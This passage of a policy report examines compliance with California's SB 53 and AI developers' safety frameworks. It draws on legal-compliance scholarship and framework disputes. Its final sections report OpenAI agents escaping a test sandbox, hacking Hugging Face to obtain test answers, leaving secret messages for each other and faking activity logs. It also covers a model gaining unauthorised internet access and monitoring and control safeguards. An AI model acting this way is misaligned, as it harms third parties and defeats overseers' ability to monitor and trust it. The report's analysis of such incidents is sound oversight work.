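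The paper recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, reviewing the rule often and updating it quickly. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions and recommend changes each year from 2027, but only the legislature can make those changes. An earlier draft let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power in the same round of amendments.

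Firms can also deliberately design products around a proxy. In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to fit within the limits and sold them there as the A800 and H800. The Commerce Department didn't restrict the modified chips until October 2023, a year after the first rules. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

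### Passing the test and polluting the road

When the law specifies a test in great detail, companies can game it, as happened with vehicle emissions testing. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted installing software in about 11 million diesel cars to detect when they were undergoing an official test. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. American law bans such software, known as a defeat device, so Volkswagen was violating the law rather than minimally complying with it.

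The carbon dioxide figures for European cars are a better example of a specification gap, because carmakers could lower them largely by lawful means. The old laboratory test was short and gentle, and it allowed choices such as starting with a fully charged battery or testing at the warm end of the permitted temperature range. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared official figures with fuel use that drivers recorded. Real emissions exceeded the official figure by roughly 9% for cars sold in 2001 and 42% for cars sold in 2015. Some of the difference comes from things the test left out, such as air conditioning. But drivers' habits can hardly explain why the gap more than quadrupled. Carmakers also learned to get lower test results without reducing real emissions by as much.

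The EU responded from 2017 with a more realistic laboratory test for new car models, and with road tests for pollutants such as nitrogen oxides. So a precise rule can improve, as long as someone measures the real result independently and has the power to change the test. Both conditions are harder to meet with AI. Researchers could attach equipment to a car's exhaust and drive it around, but there is no equivalent way to measure how close an AI model has come to contributing to a catastrophe.

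### What each form of law gets wrong

Suppose a legislature wants to stop models from helping people build biological weapons. If it prescribes a particular test, a developer can comply by running that test even long after it is outdated. If it sets a performance standard, such as blocking 99% of a fixed set of 2,000 requests, the developer can tune its filter to those requests and do little about those a real attacker would make. Management-based regulation lets the developer replace an outdated test immediately, but also lets it choose an easy test in the first place. A disclosure duty might expose that choice if the developer has to describe the test precisely and someone competent reads the description.

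The choice between these forms therefore depends partly on which mistakes the state can correct. Prescriptive rules and performance standards need an agency that can rewrite them quickly, while management-based regulation needs one that can reject a weak plan. California gave no agency the power to rewrite requirements for the substance of a framework or to reject a framework because its substance is weak.

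## Do open legal duties make firms do less or more?

A vague duty can make a company take more care or less. Managers who don't know how much care a court will demand may spend extra to be safe, or they may decide that no sensible amount of care would protect them and spend nothing. Economists have a simple model that predicts when each happens, but it assumes that the court can see how careful the company was, and sociologists have found that courts often see little more than the paperwork.

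### Guessing what a court will demand

*Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1984) introduced the model. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) covers its simplest version, in which the penalty is fixed, among other cases.

Suppose a law requires "adequate" care, and a company spends x million dollars on it. F(x) is the chance that a court will accept this as enough, and it rises with x. If the court doesn't accept it, the company pays a penalty of D million dollars. The company therefore chooses x to minimise its expected total cost:

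x + D × (1 − F(x))

Spending another $1 million raises the chance of passing by roughly f(x), the height of the probability curve at that point. This saves the company D × f(x) in expected penalties. It should keep spending as long as the saving exceeds the extra $1 million, and stop when the two are equal:

D × f(x) = 1

With a bell-shaped curve, this usually happens at two levels of spending, one on each side of the peak. The company would save money by moving in either direction from the lower level, so only the higher one can be its best choice. But the higher level might still cost more than spending nothing and risking the penalty, so the company has to compare those two options.

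The table uses invented numbers, and all amounts are in millions of dollars. The company thinks the court's standard follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of $10 million. The standard deviation measures how unsure the company is. It sees about a two-thirds chance that the standard lies within one standard deviation of the mean.

| Penalty D | Standard deviation | Best spending | Chance of failing | Expected total cost | Cost of spending nothing |
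|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 (a clear rule) | 10 | 0% | 10 | 40 |
| 40 | 2 | 14.1 | 2% | 14.9 | 40 |
| 40 | 10 | 19.7 | 17% | 26.3 | 33.7 |
| 40 | 20 | 0 | 69% | 27.7 | 27.7 |
| 12 | 0 (a clear rule) | 10 | 0% | 10 | 12 |
| 12 | 2 | 0 | Almost 100% | 12 | 12 |

When the penalty is $40 million, a little uncertainty makes the company more careful. Spending $10 million would leave it with an even chance of failing, so it spends $14.1 million. With a standard deviation of $10 million, it spends nearly $20 million and still has a one-in-six chance of failing. With a standard deviation of $20 million, another $1 million of spending never saves more than about $0.8 million in expected penalties, so the company spends nothing. The change is abrupt. The company still spends about $15 million when the standard deviation is $15 million, but just beyond that its spending drops to zero.

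A low expected penalty can have the same effect even when the law is only slightly vague. Suppose a 30% chance of investigation reduces the expected penalty from $40 million to $12 million. The company would obey a clear rule at $10 million, because that is less than the expected penalty. But under a vague rule with a standard deviation of 2, if it spends anything, its best option is $12.6 million, and the remaining risk of a penalty brings the total to $13.8 million, so doing nothing is cheaper. The company would start spending only if the expected penalty reached about $14 million, and it would then jump from nothing to nearly $13 million.

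No company in this model spends more than D on care, because doing nothing costs at most D. A maximum penalty of $1 million, as in SB 53, would therefore not lead companies to spend much on care by itself.

The model also applies only if a court might be strict. A developer with a thin but honest framework has little reason to expect strictness under SB 53. It has more reason to worry about a negligence claim or the European Commission, and in those cases the open wording could make it more careful.

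*Probabilistic Compliance* (Raskolnikov, 2017) uses nearly the same formula for a company that stands to lose a benefit, such as a tax exemption. It also reruns simulations from *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986). In these simulations, lower numbers mean more care, as with driving speed, and 500 is best for society. When uncertainty grows from a standard deviation of 1 to 100, the driver slows from 497 to 407. At 1,000, the driver speeds up to 626. Craswell and Calfee concluded that uncertainty can lead to too much care or too little. But the driver's chance of satisfying the court falls each time, from nearly 100% to 82% and then 45%.

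Raskolnikov argues on this basis that regulators are often wrong to value vague laws because they frighten people. A frightened company makes more effort but is less likely to comply. The argument is good if the aim is compliance, as it might be for a tax authority, but weaker for a law meant to prevent catastrophes, where the extra effort may be worthwhile even if the company loses in court.

Raskolnikov also doubts the most extreme simulations. Their very wide bell curve gives a company a fair chance of passing without any effort (31% in the fourth row of the table), and real courts are rarely that unpredictable. If that is right, vagueness alone may seldom make companies give up. This doubt doesn't apply to the example with the $12 million penalty, because a company that spends nothing there is almost certain to fail.

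Some experimental evidence supports the basic pattern. In *Behavior Under Vague Standards*, Hoeppner and Lyhs (2016) varied how unpredictable a legal threshold was in a laboratory experiment. Participants were too careful only when the threshold was slightly unpredictable, and were not careful enough when it was very unpredictable. Fewer of their choices complied as the threshold became less predictable.

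### What the model leaves out

A fixed penalty is a simplification, because in a negligence case the company pays for harm. If it has to pay for all the harm that happened, uncertainty can make it too careful or not careful enough. But Calfee and Craswell show that uncertainty can make the company less careful, but not more careful, when it has to pay only for the harm that adequate care would have prevented.

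*Legal Error* (Schwartz 1998) explains the difference with an example from the legal scholar Kahan. The owner of a cricket ground needs a fence to protect passers-by. Ten feet is the best height, because an eleventh foot would cost more than the injuries it prevented, but the courts will mistakenly demand eleven. If the owner builds a ten-foot fence, he owes nothing for balls that fly over higher than eleven feet, because the taller fence wouldn't have stopped them either. He pays only for injuries from balls that pass between ten and eleven feet. That costs him less than the extra foot of fence, so he builds to ten feet.

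Schwartz suggests that courts may reason this way when the two kinds of harm are easy to separate, and may otherwise hold the defendant liable for all of it. After an AI-assisted attack, it would be very hard to tell which victims a better filter would have saved, so a developer that lost such a case might owe damages for all of them. That would be a strong reason to take extra care. But Schwartz also warns that there was almost no evidence about which mistakes courts make or how these affect behaviour.

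*Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) points out that regulators with limited resources may go after the worst violations, perhaps because these are easier to prove. The risk of enforcement then rises with how badly a company fails the standard, but a company that barely passes is as safe as one that passes easily. An AI developer might conclude that it only needs to avoid having the thinnest framework in the industry.

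The model also takes the company's beliefs about the law as given, but these come largely from lawyers. Raskolnikov describes how legal advice can drift. Suppose a tax benefit requires a company to transfer "substantially all" of its assets. Lawyers first advise that 80% should be enough, and some clients act on that advice. If the tax authority doesn't object, the lawyers start to treat 80% as safe and tell other clients that somewhat less should be enough. Companies then do less and less to comply, though the law hasn't changed. Raskolnikov calls this account somewhat speculative because it rests on experience in private practice and conversations with other experts. The drift could be faster for AI, because every developer's lawyers can read the thinnest published framework that the Attorney General hasn't challenged.

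People may also respond differently to an unclear law than to uncertain enforcement. In the model, a company cares only about what it expects to pay. The legal scholars Yuval Feldman and Doron Teichman tested whether people think this way by giving several hundred students in Israel and the United States different versions of a hypothetical case. In some versions the law was clear but the authorities might not enforce it, and in others the law was unclear. Students were less inclined to comply when the law was unclear, even though the expected payoff was the same.

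A plausible explanation is that people can exploit a vague law while believing they are obeying it, but know they are breaking the law when they exploit weak enforcement. An executive who would never break a written promise might be comfortable reading the word "approaches" generously. But the participants were students answering questions about an imaginary case, while a large company has lawyers, committees and much more money at stake.

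The model's most doubtful assumption for AI laws is that the court observes x, the company's real spending on care. A court that sees only manuals, training records and job titles will base its decision on those. The company then does best to spend on manuals until another million dollars' worth would no longer pay for itself.

### When paperwork passes for care

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied a similar question in American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but didn't clearly define it. *Organizations and Law*, the Talking About Organizations podcast's summary of her 1992 article, explains that employers had to work out for themselves what "discrimination" meant and how to measure their compliance.

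In Edelman's national survey of 346 organisations, many had created equal opportunity offices and written anti-discrimination rules, and those with closer ties to government tended to do so earlier. These measures visibly signalled that the employer took the law seriously, but left managers fairly free to hire and promote as before. This is symbolic compliance, which means adopting policies, offices and documents that signal compliance without changing conduct much.

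Edelman thought employers were especially likely to respond like this when a law was ambiguous, regulated procedures more than results, and was weakly enforced. SB 53 arguably fits all three. But her survey recorded which offices and rules existed, so it couldn't show how much discrimination there was. She also recognised that the staff of such an office may come to believe in its purpose and start pressing managers to change.

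Symbolic compliance becomes a more serious problem when courts accept it. In a 2011 article, Edelman and four colleagues analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to infer fair treatment from the existence of a policy or grievance procedure, without asking whether it worked. Employers had created these procedures in response to a vague law, and courts gradually adopted the employers' interpretation of what the law required.

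In 1998 the Supreme Court gave employers a partial defence against harassment claims. When a supervisor harasses an employee but doesn't dismiss or demote them, the employer can escape liability by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedures it offered. A written policy helps to show both, but the Court didn't accept that merely having one was enough. In one of the two cases that established the defence, the city of Boca Raton lost partly because it had never given its harassment policy to its beach lifeguards.

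Courts seem to be less deferential about the safety of technology. Hurwitz and Lu's *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* surveyed reported decisions on negligence and defective products and found that courts almost never treat compliance with a technical standard as conclusive. An AI developer therefore shouldn't count on its framework to defeat a negligence claim. Courts may defer less here than in Edelman's cases because an accident leaves evidence that something went wrong, while a judge in a discrimination case has to work out why a manager didn't promote someone. If so, symbolic compliance would be safest for an AI developer before any disaster, when there are only documents to judge it by.

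Precise laws invite a different trick. Doreen McBarnet, a sociologist of law, uses the term "creative compliance" for arrangements that satisfy the letter of a rule and defeat its purpose. Her examples come mostly from tax and company accounts. American accounting practice once let a company keep a financing vehicle's debts off its own balance sheet if independent investors put in at least 3% of the vehicle's capital. Companies, most famously Enron, therefore set up vehicles with about 3% of outside money. (Some of Enron's didn't have even that, so they broke the rule outright.)

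Replacing the 3% rule with a broad principle, such as a duty to report the economic substance of a transaction, may not end creative compliance. British accounting regulators adopted a standard like this in 1994. But McBarnet and her co-author Christopher Whelan noticed that companies and their advisers respond to broad principles by asking for detailed guidance, which gives them new limits to design around. McBarnet's evidence consists of cases and interviews, so it is better at showing how creative compliance works than how common it is.

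The same dispute came up over privacy programmes, the policies, staff and procedures with which companies handle personal data. The legal scholar Ari Waldman interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives at firms selling compliance products, and also read industry literature and watched product demonstrations. He concluded that privacy law was changing as employment law had. Companies were handing their legal duties to compliance staff and outside vendors, who turned them into checklists, impact assessments and records that a regulator might ask to see. The engineers he interviewed often thought about privacy narrowly, as a matter of notices or security, and privacy had little influence on what they designed.

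In a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that became final in 2012, for example, Facebook agreed to run a comprehensive privacy programme and have an outside firm assess it every two years. The accounting firm PwC found the programme effective for the two years to February 2017. During that period Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data about its users without their permission.

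### When open duties lead companies to do more

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, scholars of law and information, had reached a far more hopeful conclusion about much the same American law. In 2011 they published interviews with nine chief privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders. Most of these companies' duties were open, since the FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices and no statute lists them all.

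The privacy officers said that this openness had made their companies do more. They couldn't be sure what the FTC would object to next, so they had to think about what customers would expect and resent. The FTC was bringing cases, publishing settlements and holding workshops, and each new case gave privacy officers an argument to use with their bosses. State laws also required companies to tell customers when their data had been stolen, so a security failure could quickly become a scandal. The officers said that narrower rules would have turned their work into box-ticking.

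Their 2015 book, *Privacy on the Ground*, added interviews in Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. Privacy work was most deeply embedded in companies in the United States and Germany, even though the two countries have very different laws. It seemed more like legal paperwork in France and Spain, where companies faced more detailed formal requirements.

This is roughly what the economic model predicts when the standard is uncertain, the penalty is serious and the regulator is active. But Bamberger and Mulligan chose respected companies and interviewed the people whose job was to make privacy a priority. Waldman deliberately interviewed people lower in the hierarchy, who write the software. Neither side used a random sample or measured how well the companies protected anyone's data. Both accounts could be true, since uncertainty about the FTC may have given privacy officers more influence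 with senior managers without changing the work of most engineers.

*Shades of Green* (2003), by Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton, has better measurements of what companies did. It covers 14 pulp mills in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States. Pulp mills discharge waste water, so the researchers could compare pollution figures as well as interview managers and regulators. Most of the mills did better than their permits required in at least some respects.

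Differences between legal regimes explained surprisingly little of the remaining variation between mills. The study gives more weight to managers' attitudes and to the "social licence", the demands that neighbours, environmental groups and the wider public make of a company. A mill that angers its town can face protests, lawsuits and trouble with its next permit, and the town may press politicians for stricter rules. Some mills therefore spent money controlling smells that no regulator had told them to control.

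The social licence had limits, though. The largest and most expensive improvements, such as those that cut pollution from chlorine bleaching, came mostly when regulators required them or were about to. Competition left the mills little money for costly measures that their rivals weren't taking. With only 14 mills, the study can't separate the effects of local pressure and management very precisely.

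### What separates the two outcomes

Companies did more when outsiders could notice poor performance and penalize it. People who live near a pulp mill can smell its pollution, and customers receive a letter when a company loses their data. A rejected job applicant usually doesn't know how the employer treated the other candidates, and so has to argue about the employer's procedures. Open wording alone doesn't explain why companies did more in some fields than in others, since American employment law and American privacy law were both vague.

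How much firms do also depends on whether regulators and courts can change their minds about what is enough. The FTC could object to a practice it had previously ignored, which gave privacy officers a reason to improve practices before it objected. By contrast, once judges had accepted grievance procedures as evidence of fairness, employers that already had them had less reason to do more.

AI developers fall between these cases. The public can read their frameworks and will notice some incidents, but outsiders can't detect a weak biology test. Public pressure should therefore improve the frameworks more than the testing behind them. Putting pressure on the testing requires someone with access to the model and the staff, and the power to say that the work isn't good enough.

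## Have AI developers kept to the safety frameworks they wrote?

Outsiders can't fully answer this because they see the frameworks and some test results but little of the work behind them. No court has yet ruled on whether a developer broke its own framework, but there have been several public disputes, over quite different behaviour. A developer may break a commitment, which violates SB 53 if the commitment is in its legal framework. It may also read a commitment narrowly or rewrite it. Rewriting is lawful if the developer publishes and justifies the change. Some developers have also taken precautions that no statute required.

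### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-documented dispute began on 5 February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two danger levels, High and Critical, for cybersecurity and two other areas. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, says this was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was this capable, but it had passed all three of the company's warning tests, so OpenAI couldn't rule it out and applied the High level as a precaution.

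A High rating in cybersecurity requires OpenAI, among other things, to have safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning heavy use inside the company. These safeguards should stop the model from acting against OpenAI's intentions, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's systems. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place and had therefore violated SB 53. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance".

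OpenAI had already addressed the issue in a note in the system card, writing that it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous and could be read as requiring these safeguards for every model rated High in cybersecurity. It had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

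The framework gives this reading some support. Its table of cybersecurity requirements has one column for risks and another for safeguards. The words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appear in the risk column, where OpenAI explains how a model that is good at hacking might get around its controls. Elsewhere, OpenAI writes that it selects safeguards by first working out how the listed risk could arise. If the risk requires an autonomous model, a model without autonomy arguably needs no safeguard against it.

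But the safeguards column doesn't mention autonomy. It limits the misuse safeguards to external deployment and the misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal deployment, so whoever drafted it could easily have added a condition about autonomy. An appendix is even harder to reconcile with OpenAI's reading. It lists ways for OpenAI to show that it has dealt with misalignment risks, including using tests of long-range autonomy to show that the model can't act alone. That option would be almost pointless if the requirement never applied to models that can't act alone.

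At least one outsider had read the table the strict way long before the dispute. In April 2025, the AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that a High cybersecurity rating "probably" triggered misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment.

Even on the strict reading, OpenAI could have complied by showing that the model lacked autonomy, but its evidence for this was thin. It acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model completes by typing commands into a computer. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the conclusion.

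Other results in the system card are mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of the attack scenarios in OpenAI's simulated networks, compared with 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI said this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. But when Irregular, a security company, tested it on a set of multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints, it didn't solve any of them.

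So OpenAI may well have been right about the model. The critics' best argument is about the burden of proof. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that if a company can't rule out dangerous autonomy, it has to treat the model as dangerously autonomous. OpenAI had applied this principle to the model's hacking skills but not to its autonomy. The Midas Project added that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

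OpenAI did have one relevant safeguard, since it had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months. But it reviewed the model's actions only afterwards, and it conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards.

The strict reading seems better, and on that reading OpenAI probably broke its framework, though a court could reasonably disagree. OpenAI disclosed the facts that its critics used against it, so this looks more like a convenient interpretation than a concealed breach. Mowshowitz, who thought the violation was clear, pointed out that a penalty would punish OpenAI for making a good commitment and for being honest about not meeting it. He also thought the possible fines were too small to justify delaying the release by even a day.

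No penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public. In February, the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Attorney General Rob Bonta said that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. His accusations don't address how OpenAI read the framework in February.

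### Google, xAI and the scope of a promise

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher summarises similar complaints by the Midas Project about other companies. Her account comes from the group making the accusations, and the companies would probably describe some of the events differently.

Google's framework calls for new risk evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had carried out further safety evaluations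 before the launch. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects from the timing that Deep Think had already been running on this new model. If she is right, Google gave people access to a new model for seven days while citing tests of the old one, though it may have done adequate tests without publishing them.

The facts are clearer in xAI's case because the company had committed to a numerical threshold. Its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. The company said the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher answers that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a model that acts on its own, as coding models often do.

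SB 53 wasn't yet in force, so xAI can't have violated it. But the episode suggests that even precise promises can be hard to enforce. When a model is clearly over a numerical limit, the company can still argue that the limit doesn't cover that model.

### How reviewers have graded the frameworks

Systematic reviews mostly assess what companies have written. In late 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues from the non-profit SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and deals with risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The highest-scoring company could have reached 52% by adopting the best practices already present in the other 11 frameworks.

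The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades companies on their safety frameworks and on other areas such as current harms and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade of the eight companies, a C+. The overall grade combines all these areas, so it can't show whether a company kept a particular promise.

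Jennifer Wang and colleagues came closer to checking this in 2025, but for an older set of promises, eight voluntary commitments made to the White House in 2023. They scored 16 companies using only what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. Eleven companies scored zero on securing their model weights. Some of them may have had good security without disclosing it, so the study partly measured how much companies disclosed.

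There is much less evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks. Gallagher cites the International AI Safety Report 2026, the work of more than 100 experts, which found that outside assessments of compliance were still limited.

### One document for the law and another for everything else

The Midas Project's complaint assumed that SB 53 required OpenAI to follow its Preparedness Framework. That became harder to argue in May 2026, when OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as its framework under SB 53. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

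| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Areas | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
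| A model that removes bottlenecks to hacking | High: security controls, safeguards against misuse, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Tier 2: "appropriate" mitigations |
| A model that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | Critical: halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Tier 3: no deployment while the remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level |

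OpenAI has good reasons to keep two documents. The legal one is broader in some respects, because California's definition of catastrophic risk covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, and the EU expects companies to consider manipulation. But the most demanding commitments are only in the Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary. The legal document describes Tier 3 in almost the same words that the framework uses for Critical, without the promise to halt development. It also states that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain" input from outside experts, which is close to the invented thin entry on third parties earlier in this report.

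Anthropic separated its documents first. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, dating from 2023, matched dangerous capabilities with specific safeguards and committed the company to pause if it couldn't provide them. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. The company said the voluntary policy would still express its view of best practice, which might go beyond the law or differ from it. Gallagher calls the compliance framework significantly thinner because it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding mitigations to them. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to satisfy.

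This is minimal compliance with SB 53, but it might still be better than using one document for everything, because Anthropic's lawyers might then have weakened the voluntary policy. With two documents, the company can keep publishing ambitious plans without risking a fine each time it falls short, but the state can't easily enforce those plans. The state might still have a case if a company falsely told the public that it followed its voluntary policy, since SB 53 also bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

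### Dropping the promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dropping the core commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. The new version added regular public risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

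Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. Crossing a threshold could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown, which he said created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

Karnofsky's argument deserves to be taken seriously, because a company that would lose billions by admitting that its model is dangerous has a strong motive to look less hard for danger. It might be more honest if it had less to lose, but the admission would also matter less, because the company would no longer have to stop. The argument better supports having someone outside the company judge whether a model has crossed the threshold.

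Kaplan's reason raises the problem that a pause by one company might not make anyone safer if it just lets less careful competitors take the lead. Gallagher accepts much of this, writing that the policy failed because its requirements "applied to Anthropic alone". She concludes that the same substantive standards should apply to every company. She also quotes two researchers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

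The change was lawful. It would also have been lawful if the Responsible Scaling Policy had been Anthropic's legal framework, as long as Anthropic published and justified the change.

The Future of Life Institute's latest index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models approached certain red lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* in July 2026. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has also allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

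### Pauses that no statute required

A few months after Anthropic dropped its commitment, OpenAI did pause some of its training. In July 2026, some of its models broke out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's largest planned training run remained on hold after those two weeks.

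OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI said it wouldn't charge customers for the extra computing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic said it did not need to slow down.

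A second pause came in September, when OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training exploited a flaw in the company's network configuration and gained limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. By November the company had introduced safety cases and a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development or use. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company also trains frontier models without live internet access, and it held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

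No AI safety statute required any of this, and it was expensive. But the August pause didn't go entirely beyond what OpenAI had already promised. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had committed to halt development of any model that reached the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* that several experts thought the models behind the Hugging Face attack had already reached that level. OpenAI didn't answer her question about this. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading supported the experts but acknowledged that the wording left room for dispute. One version of the Critical test requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in this attack may not have been severe enough.

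On 7 August OpenAI determined that another model, Astra, might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities. It required its strictest security controls for all work on Astra and kept many tasks paused, but let some training continue where those controls were in place. This kept the promise if the new controls met a "Critical standard", which OpenAI had left undefined in 2025. The promise was loose enough to allow several responses, though OpenAI's response was substantial.

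It's also unclear how much of this effort was voluntary in a broader sense, since it followed an embarrassing attack on another company and political pressure was growing. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements giving four outside organisations access to its internal models, data and staff. It linked the agreements to its commitments under an agreement with the White House. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed them because nobody had forced OpenAI to sign. He also noted that they fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September, which was to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

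The terms are still fairly demanding. One of the four organisations, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

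## What happened when a serious AI incident fell outside the reporting duty?

The attack on Hugging Face that led to OpenAI's August pause was also the first big test of SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents. The state office that receives the reports concluded that the duty didn't apply. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway and later asked California to strengthen the law. In November the state sued the company under much older laws.

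### Models that left their test

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from its own agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it hadn't released.

OpenAI had been measuring how good these models were at hacking. To measure this accurately, KQED explains, the company switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, and confined the models to an isolated environment. The models found a way onto the internet, worked out that Hugging Face might have the answers to their test, and broke in to get them. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the environment or attack another company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI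 connected it to the test.

In late August two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation they had carried out with OpenAI's permission. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 700 agents had joined the attack. METR found that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs.

### Was this a critical safety incident?

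SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois define such incidents the same way, but their laws weren't in force in July. The definition, as AGORA reproduces it, covers four kinds of event. The table compares the attack with this definition and with the broader one in the July 2025 draft of SB 53.

| Event | What the final law requires | Did the attack qualify? | Would it have qualified under the July 2025 draft? |
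|---|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them | Death or bodily injury | No | Apparently not |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Resulting harm | No, the damage was far too small | No |
| A developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | No | Probably, because damage to property was enough |
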